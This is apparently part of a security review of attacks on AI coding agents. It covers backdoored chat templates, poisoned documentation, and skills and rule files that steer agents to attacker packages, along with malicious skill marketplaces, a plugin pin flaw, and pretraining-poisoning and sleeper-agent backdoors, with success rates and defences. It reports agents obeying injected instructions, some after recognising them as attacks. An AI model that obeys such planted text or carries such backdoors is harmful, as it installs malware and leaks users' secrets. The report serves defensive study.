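A similar flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, let chat templates execute arbitrary code until it was fixed in 2024. The fix doesn't stop the backdoors that Fogel and colleagues built, because they only add text to the model's input.

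### What formats, hashes, signatures and inventories prove

| Safeguard | What it establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Data-only format | Reading the weights does not run code from the file. | Whether the model needs separate code, and whether its weights or template contain a backdoor |
| Hash | The file is identical to the one from which someone computed the hash. | Who made the file, and whether it was safe to begin with |
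| Signature | The holder of a certain key signed these files, and they have not changed since. | Whether the signer is honest and knew what the files contained |
| Bill of materials | The author of the list says that the system contains these components. | Whether the list is complete and correct |

None of the four shows how a model behaves.

Signatures are still useful against tampering after release. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing tool lists every file in a model's folder with its hash. If the template is in the folder and someone later changes it, its hash will no longer match the list. But someone who republishes an altered model can sign it too, so users have to check that the signature belongs to the developer they meant to trust. According to OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation that runs the signing project, the team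 that trains a model is usually not the one that deploys it.

A signature also reveals little about a model's training. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes trusted records of how a model was made as "a future step".

A *bill of materials* is an inventory of a system's components. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of what this inventory should contain for AI systems. It includes each model's producer, version, hash and lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned from. The guidance allows the hash to cover the weights, the model file or other related files. An inventory that gives only a hash of the weights would seem to meet this description but would not reveal a changed template. Buyers can ask for a hash of every file.

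Inventories are most useful after someone discovers a bad component, because a company can look up which of its systems use it. Their lineage records are harder to rely on. Sharif notes in a proposal for an internet standard that the common formats record lineage without cryptographic verification.

OWASP recommends signatures, hashes and inventories. It also recommends testing a model extensively for the team's intended use, because an attacker can tune a model to pass published benchmarks. It adds that attackers can tamper with models through shared services that merge or convert them.

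### Testing the original and deploying a copy

Suppose a team wants to use an open model in its coding agent. It downloads the developer's 16-bit weights, verifies the signature and reads the chat template. It then runs 2,000 requests from its own projects and finds no suspicious packages. The 16-bit weights need too much memory for the team's machines, so it deploys a 4-bit GGUF copy that a volunteer published.

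| Evidence or safeguard | Does it still apply to the copy? |
|---|---|
| The developer's hash and signature | No. Conversion creates a new file. |
| Review of the template | Only if the template in the copy is identical. |
| Scan for code that runs on loading | No. The team has to scan the new file and the software that loads it. |
| Scores on coding tests | As a rough guide, because quantised copies usually perform much like the original. |
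| No suspicious packages in 2,000 requests | No. The volunteer may have altered the model, or rounding may have activated a backdoor. |
| The developer's bill of materials | Only as background, and only if the copy really comes from that original. |
| Approved package list, internal mirror and sandbox | Yes. They work in the same way whichever model suggests a package. |

The volunteer's own hash or signature shows that the team received the file the volunteer published, but not that the volunteer started from the developer's weights.

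The team could check this by converting the original with the same tool, version and settings. If the result is identical to the volunteer's file, the copy is genuine. A difference would be inconclusive, because a small change in the software can also alter the output. Either way, the team now has its own copy, and deploying that one is simpler.

If the team converts the model itself, it is protected from a dishonest volunteer, but not from an original designed to misbehave after quantisation. The team therefore has to repeat its 2,000 requests on the 4-bit copy, with the template and software it will use in production. Liu and Yan recommend comparing a model's behaviour at full precision and at each quantised setting. The team can list the package names that only the 4-bit copy suggests and review each one. Some differences will be harmless effects of rounding.

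If the copy suggests no hostile package in the 2,000 repeated requests, the team can be 95% confident that it would suggest one in fewer than about 0.15% of similar requests. The test could still miss a backdoor if none of the requests contains its trigger.

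## Documentation, skills and rule files that change which package is suggested

A model whose files are all genuine can still suggest a hostile package if someone has tampered with the text it reads while working. An altered chat template inserts such text from within the model's files. Text from outside those files reaches the model in two main ways.

For each request, many coding assistants search a collection of manuals, forum answers and code for similar passages and add the best matches to the prompt. A poisoned document therefore affects only the requests for which the search finds it.

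Skills and rule files hold instructions that persist across tasks. A *skill* is a set of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain kind of work. A *rule file*, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, holds general guidance that the agent loads in every session.

An attacker who alters documentation, skills or rule files chooses the package name in advance, whereas slopsquatting depends on names that models invent. Three experiments measured how often these attacks work. *ImportSnare* poisoned retrieved documentation. Liu and colleagues altered skills in *Trust Me, Import This* (May 2026), an attack they call Dependency Steering. Wang, Jiang and colleagues altered rule files in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026). They are not the group behind the PinTrace benchmark.

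| | *ImportSnare* | Liu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered text | Retrieved documentation | Skills | Rule files |
| Models | Six, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Five open models with up to 32 billion weights | 13 models in eight coding agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| What counts as success | The answer imports the attacker's package | The answer names the package in an import line, install command or manifest entry | Two measures: the code imports the package, and the package runs |
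| Did the test include installation? | No | No | Yes, from a local copy of PyPI |

### Poisoned documentation

*ImportSnare* built searchable databases from public code datasets in Python, Rust and JavaScript. It added text to genuine documents about popular libraries, some to move the document up in the search results and some to recommend the attacker's package. It used 80% of a set of real programming questions to prepare the documents and the remaining 20% to test the attack. For each test question, the model received the ten best matches. In Python and Rust, usually five or more of these were poisoned.

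Results varied widely between models. When the target was the charting library Matplotlib, 67.7% of GPT-4o-mini's answers imported the attacker's package, compared with 3.2% of GPT-4 Turbo's. The study tested 21 attacker names on six models, and the success rate exceeded 50% in 12 of the 126 combinations, nine of which involved Rust libraries. No model exceeded 16.3% in JavaScript.

The study's abstract also lists the Python library seaborn among those with success rates above 50%. Seaborn's rate passed 50% for two of the six models, and only with an attacker name that contained the word "malware". Every seaborn rate is a multiple of one-fifteenth, so the test probably used just 15 questions.

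The attack can work with few poisoned documents. With DeepSeek V3 and Matplotlib, it began to succeed more often once poisoned documents made up 0.01% of the database. This figure may make the attack look easier than it is, because most of the database had nothing to do with Matplotlib. The poisoned documents were 3% of those that mentioned the library, and 3% of all web pages about Matplotlib would be a great many. The researchers argue, plausibly, that a document's search rank matters more than its share of the database, but they could not test this on a database the size of the web.

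Ordinary quality checks would probably miss the attack. For three Python libraries, the researchers ran a security scanner and two style checkers on code that DeepSeek V3 wrote from poisoned and from clean documentation. They found no significant differences between the two sets of code after correcting for multiple comparisons.

### Altered skills

Liu and colleagues started with harmless skills and edited them so that a model would name a chosen package during ordinary tasks. They measure success by the *targeted hallucination rate*:

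THR(S) = (1/|Q|) × Σ P(attacker's package ∈ Deps(M(S, q)))

As before, M is the agent, S is the skill, q is a request, and Deps is the set of packages named in the output. The sum runs over all requests in the test set Q. In the main tests, each model answered each request once, so the rate is the share of answers that name the attacker's package.

The main target was the Python library `requests`. Across five models and four sets of questions, the rate ranged from 21.43% for Phi-4-mini to 100% for the largest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. These figures are close to a worst case, because the researchers tuned the skills for effect and ignored how suspicious the text looked. But an attacker may not need much tuning, since a plain recommendation of the package reached up to 87.5% with the largest model. The same approach reached only 1.52% to 12.86% with Llama 3.1 8B.

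Skills tuned on one model often worked on others. Among the three Qwen models, many of these transfers had rates above 80%. Skills also worked on questions outside the tuning set, and a skill tuned on tasks for one library could redirect tasks for another. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which model the victim uses or what they will ask.

Longer skills weakened the attack on most models. With Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, the attack's success rate fell from 93.55% for a short skill to 58.06% for a medium-length one. The attack failed completely when the researchers removed the package name from the skill or disguised it heavily. A reviewer can therefore look for unfamiliar package names in a skill, but a simple text search may miss lightly disguised names, which still worked.

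### Altered rule files and a real installation

Wang and colleagues also let agents install the package. They built ten harmless stand-ins for popular Python packages. Each worked like the original but printed a message when the program used it. They put the stand-ins in a local copy of PyPI so that no outsider could install them, and turned off the agents' requests for confirmation.

The study reports two success rates. The import rate is how often the agent's code imports the stand-in, among tasks in which the agent would normally import the real package. The run rate is how often the code also runs and triggers the message, among tasks in which the agent's normal code works. In the main test, which used five open models in the agent OpenHands on tasks involving five packages, the import rate averaged 79.29% and the run rate averaged 67.68%.

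The researchers then tested newer commercial models with text they had tuned on a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B. Averaged over the five packages, the stand-in ran in 74% of tasks with GPT-5.5 in OpenHands and in 83% to 87% with two model settings in the coding agent Cursor. The rate was lowest, at 43%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code.

With Claude Code, the attack succeeded in 27 of 87 tasks that called for NumPy. In three of those 27, the model identified the instruction as an attack but followed it anyway. Of the 60 failures, the model recognised the attack and refused in 16, and used NumPy without comment in 11.

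In the remaining 33, the agent wrote the hostile import, got an error because the package was not installed, and went back to NumPy. These failures are weak evidence of whether the model can recognise an attack, because the import would have worked if an earlier task had already installed the package on the same machine.

With the same agent software, more capable models were more vulnerable. The researchers suggest that stronger models follow rule files more faithfully, which is also how Fogel and colleagues explained a similar pattern with chat templates. More popular packages were harder to replace, perhaps because models have seen more examples of their correct use.

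The attack was much weaker in existing projects. On 43 tasks that required changes across several files of a real project, the import rate was 18.60% and the run rate was 16.28%. The researchers attribute the drop to the large amount of surrounding code, which makes the malicious text a smaller part of what the model reads. An existing project may also already import the real package in many places, and the agent may follow that pattern. The test is small, but it suggests that new projects are at greater risk.

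### Scanners and simpler checks

All three groups tested ways to detect the malicious text. *ImportSnare* used DeepSeek V3 to look for suspicious content in the retrieved documents, the full prompt and the model's answer. DeepSeek V3 caught some attacks but missed many, and checking every document would be expensive.

Liu and colleagues ran eight scanning tools on five malicious skills, one tuned for each model. Five tools missed all five skills, and a sixth rated them low risk. Only Snyk Agent Red Teaming, which probes an agent with hostile inputs, and SandyClaw, which runs a skill in a sandbox, detected all of them. The researchers then rewrote a skill based on these two tools' reasons for flagging it. Snyk's tool then found no issues, and SandyClaw lowered its verdict from malicious to suspicious. The rewritten skill still achieved a rate of 65.52%, down from 89.66%.

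Wang and colleagues also measured false alarms, using 100 harmless rule files and 100 malicious ones.

| Detector | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-DeBERTa | 100% | 3% |
| PromptGuard | 46% | 5% |
| DataSentinel | 49% | 16% |
| PromptArmor | 20% | 34% |
| PIShield | 21% | 11% |

Rule files are hard to scan because these detectors look for instructions to a model, which is what rule files consist of. The false alarms matter more when malicious files are rare. The security company ESET found more than 3,000 malicious skills among roughly 900,000, or about one in 300, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). If rule files had the same rate, a batch of 30,000 would contain 100 malicious ones. PIShield would catch 79 of them and flag about 3,289 harmless files, so about one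 alarm in 43 would be real.

Checking the packages may work better than checking the text. In all three experiments, the attacker's package had a different name from the real one, so a list of approved packages would have blocked it. A registry lookup would not, because the attacker had registered the package. *ImportSnare* raises the concern that such lists would make developers depend even more on a few popular libraries. That would be bad for the wider ecosystem, but it is probably acceptable for a team with valuable secrets.

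A team can also run the same tasks with and without a new skill or rule file and compare the package names. Suppose that a skill redirects 21.43% of relevant requests, the lowest rate in Liu and colleagues' main test. The chance that 20 relevant tasks all miss it is

(1 − 0.2143)²⁰ ≈ 0.008

or less than 1%. The tasks have to involve the library that the attacker wants to replace, so the team would need about 20 for each library it relies on. It should run them in a sandbox, since the agent may install whatever the file recommends.

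### Do the assumptions hold?

All three studies assume that nobody checks the package name. In *ImportSnare*'s scenario, a developer copies the code, sees an error about a missing package and installs that package. Wang and colleagues turned off confirmations, so no person was involved. None of the three studies measured how often a developer would object.

Some of the successful package names would be easy to spot. Liu and colleagues tried a random string of letters, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B used it in every test answer. A developer who reads the code would probably question that name, but an agent that installs packages without asking would install it before anyone could. The success rates are therefore a better guide to the risk from unsupervised agents than from chat assistants.

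For documentation, the attacker also needs the victim's search software to find the poisoned text. *ImportSnare* tuned its documents on one search model and then tested three others with GPT-4o-mini. For pandas, the success rate fell from 36.0% to between 1.2% and 30.2%. Across three libraries and these three models, four of the nine combinations produced no successes. Commercial systems often re-sort their search results, which could weaken the attack further. The researchers say they also misled Cursor and GitHub Copilot in demonstrations, but give no success rates.

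The studies differ in how well their results apply to current models. The models in *ImportSnare* are outdated, and those Liu and colleagues tested are much smaller than the leading commercial ones. The rule-file study is the best guide because it includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. Its results give no reason to expect greater capability alone to solve the problem. The lower rate for Claude Code suggests that a model's training or the agent's design can help, but the study did not separate their effects.

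A model receives an instruction file without searching for it, but somebody has to install the file first. Evidence from public marketplaces shows that many people install skills from strangers.

### Malicious skills in public marketplaces

Developers share skills through online marketplaces, which grew quickly in 2026. One marketplace, skills.sh, lists more than a million skills, according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. The security company Koi first found 341 malicious skills on another, ClawHub, when it had 2,857 skills. By February 16, 2026, ClawHub had over 10,700 skills, and the malicious count had risen to 824. That is nearly 8%, far above ESET's one in 300. The figures probably differ because the companies scanned different collections and used different criteria.

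Many malicious skills contain instructions for the agent to run a harmful command directly, but don't change which package it suggests. In August 2026, the security company Zenity uncovered a campaign that ran a harmful command and also changed the suggested package. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes how an attacker copied the code and skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a similar organisation name on GitHub. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on July 5 and were harmless at first. On July 11, after the skills had gained some installs, the attacker added a malicious setup guide.

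The guide told agents that the attacker's copy was the only supported way to install Paperclip, and warned them not to use the genuine npm package. It also told them to download and run a program that searched for passwords and access keys. The main skill files described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to the guide only when Paperclip needed installing, so a reviewer who read only those files would have found nothing wrong.

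By August 2, the skills together had more than 1.7 million installs. The number of victims is unknown and could be far smaller, because the counter does not track unique users and adds together several skills from the same collection. Installing a skill also did not run the malware. An agent first had to follow the setup guide or run the attacker's code in some other way.

The attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, and a skill included instructions for agents to install one of them. Security researchers spotted the first package in under two hours and the second within an hour, while the Paperclip skills kept trending for weeks. A 24-hour waiting period for new packages, like the one pnpm applies, would have blocked both packages. It would not have stopped the Paperclip skills, which sent agents to GitHub and the attacker's server. A sandbox without secrets or access to unknown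 servers would have been more effective.

GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, but copies may remain on users' machines and in other projects. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* adds that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of empty packages whose names someone had reserved.

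### Plugins whose pinned version the agent did not check

The Paperclip skills became malicious after people had started to trust them. The usual protection against such a change is *pinning*, which ties an installation to one reviewed version, and marketplaces use it for plugins. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes a shared standard for plugins that combine skills with MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools.

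A plugin can do a lot of damage because its components run with all of the user's permissions. A marketplace can pin a plugin by recording the hash of a *commit* (a saved snapshot of the code), and the agent should then install only that snapshot. Red Hat (2026) warns that without a pin, each new installation takes whatever is on the project's default branch (its main line of development) at that moment.

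On September 17, 2026, the security company AIR reported in *Plugin4Shell* that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested a plugin's pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Git, the version-control software they used, can confuse a commit hash with a branch name. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could exploit this to deliver different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version.

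The attack required no action from a user who already had the plugin. Trent (2026) notes in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so a harmless plugin could change without anyone noticing. AIR says the flaw left millions of agents vulnerable, but that figure does not count victims. AIR benefits from publicity about the flaw because it sells a plugin marketplace and filter that it says were unaffected.

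The fix is a simple check: after downloading a plugin, the agent must identify the commit it received and stop if it doesn't match the pin. Constantin (2026) reports in *Plugin4Shell* that Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of September 21, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

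A pin preserves whatever the reviewer approved, even when an agent enforces it. Pinning the copied Paperclip skills on July 5 would have kept the harmless version, but pinning them on July 12 would have kept the malicious setup guide.

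## Poisoned pretraining data that makes an agent run a command

An attacker can also plant text in web pages that developers later collect as training data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this attack in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on web text that included poisoned documents, turned the models into agents using clean data, and measured how often the agents wrote a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script.

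The agents went through four stages of training:

1. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, most of it from the web.
2. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate example answers to users' requests.
3. In *preference training*, it learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one.
4. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely.

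Outsiders can most easily reach the first stage, because companies usually select the data for the later ones privately.

### How Hu and colleagues built the agents

The three models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights and used the design of the open Qwen3 models. Each was trained on about 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens came from poisoned documents. That is 100 million tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents. A later run lowered the poisoned share to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens.

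All training data after pretraining was clean. The models trained on about 150,000 example answers, many about shell commands, then on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and finally on 200 command-line tasks that software could check. The imagined attacker knew nothing about these stages, including the chat template the agent would use.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. One demonstrates the behaviour through an imitated conversation in which a message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The other states a rule linking the trigger to the command, in prose like that of technical documentation.

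They also compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger is a string of symbols that ordinary text doesn't contain, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The natural trigger is any file path that contains a certain company's name. Such paths already exist on that company's machines, so the attacker doesn't have to plant anything there.

### Success in 32 attempts and in one

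For each trigger, the researchers wrote about 1,000 requests and gave each one to the agent 32 times. They searched the output for the command but did not run it. A second language model classified 98.5% of the sampled commands for the natural trigger and 93.7% of those for the rare one as ones that would have worked.

The study's headline rate counts a request as a success if any of its 32 attempts produced the command. The researchers chose this measure because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-attempt rate better reflects what happens when one developer makes one request. The table gives the results for documents that state a rule, with the single-attempt rate in brackets.

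| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.6 billion | 8.0% (0.3%) | 14.2% (0.7%) | 15.4% (0.8%) | 13.1% (0.7%) |
| Natural, 1.7 billion | 2.9% (0.1%) | 55.9% (14.1%) | 56.0% (13.6%) | 51.9% (10.9%) |
| Natural, 4 billion | 30.2% (3.8%) | 92.0% (48.7%) | 91.3% (48.3%) | 92.7% (50.9%) |
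| Rare, 0.6 billion | 0.4% (0.0%) | 3.1% (0.2%) | 3.9% (0.3%) | 2.1% (0.1%) |
| Rare, 1.7 billion | 1.1% (0.0%) | 6.8% (0.8%) | 6.9% (0.8%) | 4.0% (0.4%) |
| Rare, 4 billion | 0.4% (0.0%) | 13.1% (2.2%) | 13.8% (2.3%) | 10.5% (1.8%) |

The largest finished agent produced the command in about half of single attempts with the natural trigger and about one in 55 with the rare one. Clean fine-tuning made the attack more visible, because a freshly pretrained model hasn't yet learned the chat format. Testing the model right after pretraining would therefore have underestimated the danger.

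These figures are averages of three training runs, and results varied widely between runs. With the natural trigger, the finished 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% on the headline measure.

The headline rate can also understate the risk. If 1.8% of single attempts succeed and the agent meets the trigger in 32 different tasks, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.018)³² ≈ 0.44

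or 44%. The measured rate for 32 attempts at the same request was only 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in a minority of requests. An attacker gains more from varied work than from repetition of one task.

Documents that demonstrate the behaviour were much less effective. With the 4-billion model, they reached 3.2% for the natural trigger and 0.0% for the rare one, even with 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that demonstrations teach a pattern of reply that later chat training overwrites, while a stated rule works more like knowledge that the model can apply in any format. The result makes defence harder because a filter can search for text laid out like a chat, but not for a false statement in ordinary prose in the same way.

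### Two triggers, two kinds of request

Differences between the requests may explain part of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5%. The requests with the natural trigger asked the agent to set something up, and at least some mentioned a remote setup script, so a command that downloads and runs a script was a plausible answer. The requests with the rare trigger were for unrelated tasks, such as finding recently changed files, and the researchers excluded any that involved downloading or installing. Testing both triggers on the same requests would have separated the effect of the trigger from that of the request.

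The natural trigger worked on paths the model had never seen, so the model had evidently learned more than a list of paths. After fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model's rate was 92.0% for new paths and 92.2% for paths from the poisoned documents.

### Controls and ordinary scores

Two controls link the behaviour to the poison. Models with the same training but no poisoned documents never produced the command, with or without a trigger. After the later training, poisoned models never produced it on 300 ordinary shell tasks, and they produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the researchers removed the rare trigger from the test requests.

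For the natural trigger, Hu and colleagues report no matching control using setup requests with another company's name in the path, so the backdoor might be less selective than it seems. If it fired on other setup requests, more people would be at risk, but testers would also find it sooner.

The scores on ordinary tests gave no hint of tampering:

| Test of the 4-billion model | Poisoned | Clean |
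|---|---|---|
| Average on five general benchmarks, after pretraining | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| First part of a shell command correct, after all training | 67.2% | 64.6% |
| Whole shell command exactly correct, after all training | 11.5% | 11.9% |

None of these tests contained the trigger, so they could not have revealed the backdoor. The last row also shows how weak these agents are. Commercial coding agents are far more capable, so the experiment doesn't directly show how the attack would work on them.

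### Fewer documents, and the 250-document result

Supplying 100 million poisoned tokens is a large task for an attacker, so Hu and colleagues tested whether fewer would work. They trained further 4-billion-parameter models with the rare trigger, one for each amount of poisoned data. With 100 million poisoned tokens, at least one of 32 attempts succeeded for 20.0% of requests, and the single-attempt success rate was 3.96%. The corresponding rates were 0.8% and 0.04% with 10 million tokens, and 1.4% and 0.07% with 500,000.

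The smallest amount did slightly better than the middle one, which the researchers attributed to chance. A rate of 0.07% is about 22 outputs in 32,000 attempts. The same tasks produced no commands without the trigger, so the backdoor was still there, but an attacker could hardly rely on it.

These results seem to conflict with a well-known 2025 finding. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, though 100 were not enough for any of them. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

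In that study, the trigger made the model write random text, which is a much simpler behaviour than producing one exact command in answer to a request. The researchers measured this behaviour directly after pretraining and did not test whether it would survive later stages of training. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautioned that the pattern might not hold for larger models or for more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

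Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs across all three model sizes, and the finished agents never produced the command. The comparison with the 2025 study isn't quite fair, because their documents were about 200 tokens each, compared with 1,680 in that study. Their run with 2,500 documents used roughly as much poisoned text as the 2025 study and achieved the 1.4% rate above. A few hundred documents can affect a model of any size tested, but getting it to produce a command reliably seems to take far more.

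The researchers reduced the poison less gradually for the more effective natural trigger. The 4-billion-parameter model had a 92.7% rate with 100 million poisoned tokens and 0% with about 50,000. Nobody has tested the range between those amounts, which matters most for judging how practical the attack is.

### Getting documents into the training data

The experiment also assumed that the poisoned documents would reach the training data. The researchers added them to FineWeb themselves, after its creators had filtered it. On the open web, a crawler would first have to collect the page containing the poisoned text, and the text would then have to pass filters for quality and language.

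Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated these odds for text posted in public comment sections. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, which automated posting could manage. Placing 500,000 documents, as in the main agent experiment, would take about 385 million pages. The estimated rate comes from one set of filters and no live tests, and websites that block automated comments would lower it. It also applies poorly to an attacker who publishes entire websites.

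### When later training removes a backdoor and when it does not

The clean training in this experiment had little effect on the backdoor once fine-tuning had brought it out. The best-known study of whether a developer can train a backdoor away is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They fine-tuned models to misbehave when a trigger appeared, for example by writing vulnerable code, and then applied standard safety training.

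According to the summary in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which provokes bad behaviour in order to correct it. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which made the behaviour harder to find and the models look safer than they were.

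Hubinger's group planted its backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, questioned whether a real attacker would have that access. They instead poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data and then trained the models into chatbots with clean data. Three of their four attacks survived the clean training, including one that made the model favour particular products. The fourth, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not.

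Later training may work best against a backdoor when it directly opposes the payload. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used harmful answers as the payload, and clean preference training reduced the attack success rate to nearly zero. Its preference data taught the model to refuse harmful requests, the opposite of what the backdoor did. The preference data in the agent experiment came from the same public collection but contained nothing about downloading scripts, and the backdoor survived. This explanation fits the three studies, though none of them tested it.

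Fine-tuning on unrelated tasks often weakens a backdoor without removing it. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave when the input reached a certain length, so the trigger contained no suspicious words. Ninety poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91.43% on a text-classification task. In another test, the backdoor made a model reveal its system prompt. After the researchers fine-tuned that model to classify news articles, as a company adopting it might, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model classified articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one that had never been poisoned.

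A trigger based on conversation length suits attacks on agents, because their conversations grow as they work. In a further experiment, a poisoned model tried to email the user's conversation to the attacker. It did so correctly in 1% of conversations shorter than 500 tokens and in 75% of those with 700 or more. Testing with only short prompts would have missed nearly all of this behavior.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested fine-tuning as a deliberate defence by training backdoored agents on a second, known backdoor to try to overwrite the first. This erased about 56% of the original backdoors in 115 experiments. In some of the others, the old trigger started to produce the new payload. Training away the known backdoor then removed almost all of the surviving backdoors. This is one of the more promising defences, although the study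 used only one model, with 8 billion weights.

Reinforcement learning seems to do little to remove a backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that made coding models send a file of secrets to an attacker. Fine-tuning on clean data cut its success rate from 100% to 20% in a model with 7 billion weights and to 7% in one with 30 billion. After reinforcement learning on real software problems, the rates were 20% and 8%. An attacker who prepared the smaller model to withstand later training raised the final rate to 76%. In *Kerkoporta* (2026), planting a backdoor in another coding agent lowered its normal scores, and a short phase of reinforcement learning restored them but left the backdoor almost unchanged.

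Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that clean reinforcement learning made a backdoor much stronger. They taught models to call an attacker-controlled tool. After fine-tuning, the models called it in at most 0.2% of trials. But the tool always returned correct answers, so calling it earned a higher reward than the models' own attempts. Reinforcement learning raised the rate to 40–98% on inputs like those in training and 13–30% on others.

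Training may reinforce an agent's choice of a hostile package in the same way, if the package also does what the agent needs. An agent that earns a reward whenever the project's tests pass would earn it after installing an attacker's package that makes them pass, and nothing in that reward would discourage the choice. Nobody has tested this with packages. A developer could prevent it by running reinforcement learning in an environment that offers only approved packages, and could record which packages the agent tries to install.

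### Would a much larger model be easier to poison?

In the agent experiment, the attack grew stronger with every increase in model size, and Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. That is a long extrapolation, because the largest model they tested had 4 billion weights.

Their models differed in size and also in how thoroughly they were trained for their size. All three were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which is 25 tokens per weight for the largest model and 167 for the smallest. This difference could have affected how well the backdoor lasted.

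Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with a different payload. They poisoned models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights to favour one company over another. The effect after pretraining was similar at every size. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of it, while the two largest kept less than 15%. This payload had no trigger, so it could affect every question about the two companies, and fine-tuning may have acted on it more directly.

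It is also unclear how much text an attacker would need for a large model. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, a share of 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens, far more than most attackers could place. If the absolute amount matters rather than the share, as the 250-document result suggests, 100 million tokens might still be enough. In the agent experiment, a 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents among 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% with the rare trigger, higher than any of the three models of that size with a larger share of poisoned data. This gives some support to the idea that the absolute amount matters, but it was a single run, and repeated runs in that experiment differed widely.

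Many developers now train models on extra high-quality text between pretraining and fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues did not include this stage, which could either weaken the backdoor or leave it intact.

### From a download command to a package installation

The command in the experiment fetches code from the internet and runs it, so in a sense it already installs third-party software. A command that installs a named package is similarly short and fixed in advance, and an agent can also run it with a single tool call. Hu and colleagues argue that their method could in principle plant any fixed response to a fixed trigger. An attacker could probably teach a model to install a particular package when it sees a certain company's file paths, but the researchers did not try this.

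The success rate might be lower for packages, because the attacker's script had no obvious alternative in the training data, while a request for a charting library already has well-known answers. In the rule-file experiments, popular packages were harder to replace, and the same could be true here. An attacker might succeed more often with setup tasks that have no standard solution. The experiment also leaves open whether poisoned pretraining data could make an agent adapt its payload to each project, such as by choosing a different hostile package for each programming language.

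For a defender, the two payloads differ mainly in which checks apply:

| Check | Command that downloads and runs a script | Command that installs a hostile package |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the manifest | Misses it, because no package is added | May miss it, if the agent installs without changing the manifest |
| Approved package list | Doesn't apply | Blocks it, if the installer enforces the list |
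| Waiting period for new releases | Doesn't apply | Blocks it only while the release is new |
| Approval before the agent runs a command | Works if the reviewer recognises the danger | Works if the reviewer questions the package |
| Sandbox without secrets or open network access | Prevents the download | Limits what the package can steal or send |

The download command also fetches and runs the code in one step, which merges two factors of the exposure product. The script stays on the attacker's server, so the attacker can change it at any time. With a package, a lockfile would at least keep the team on the version it first installed.

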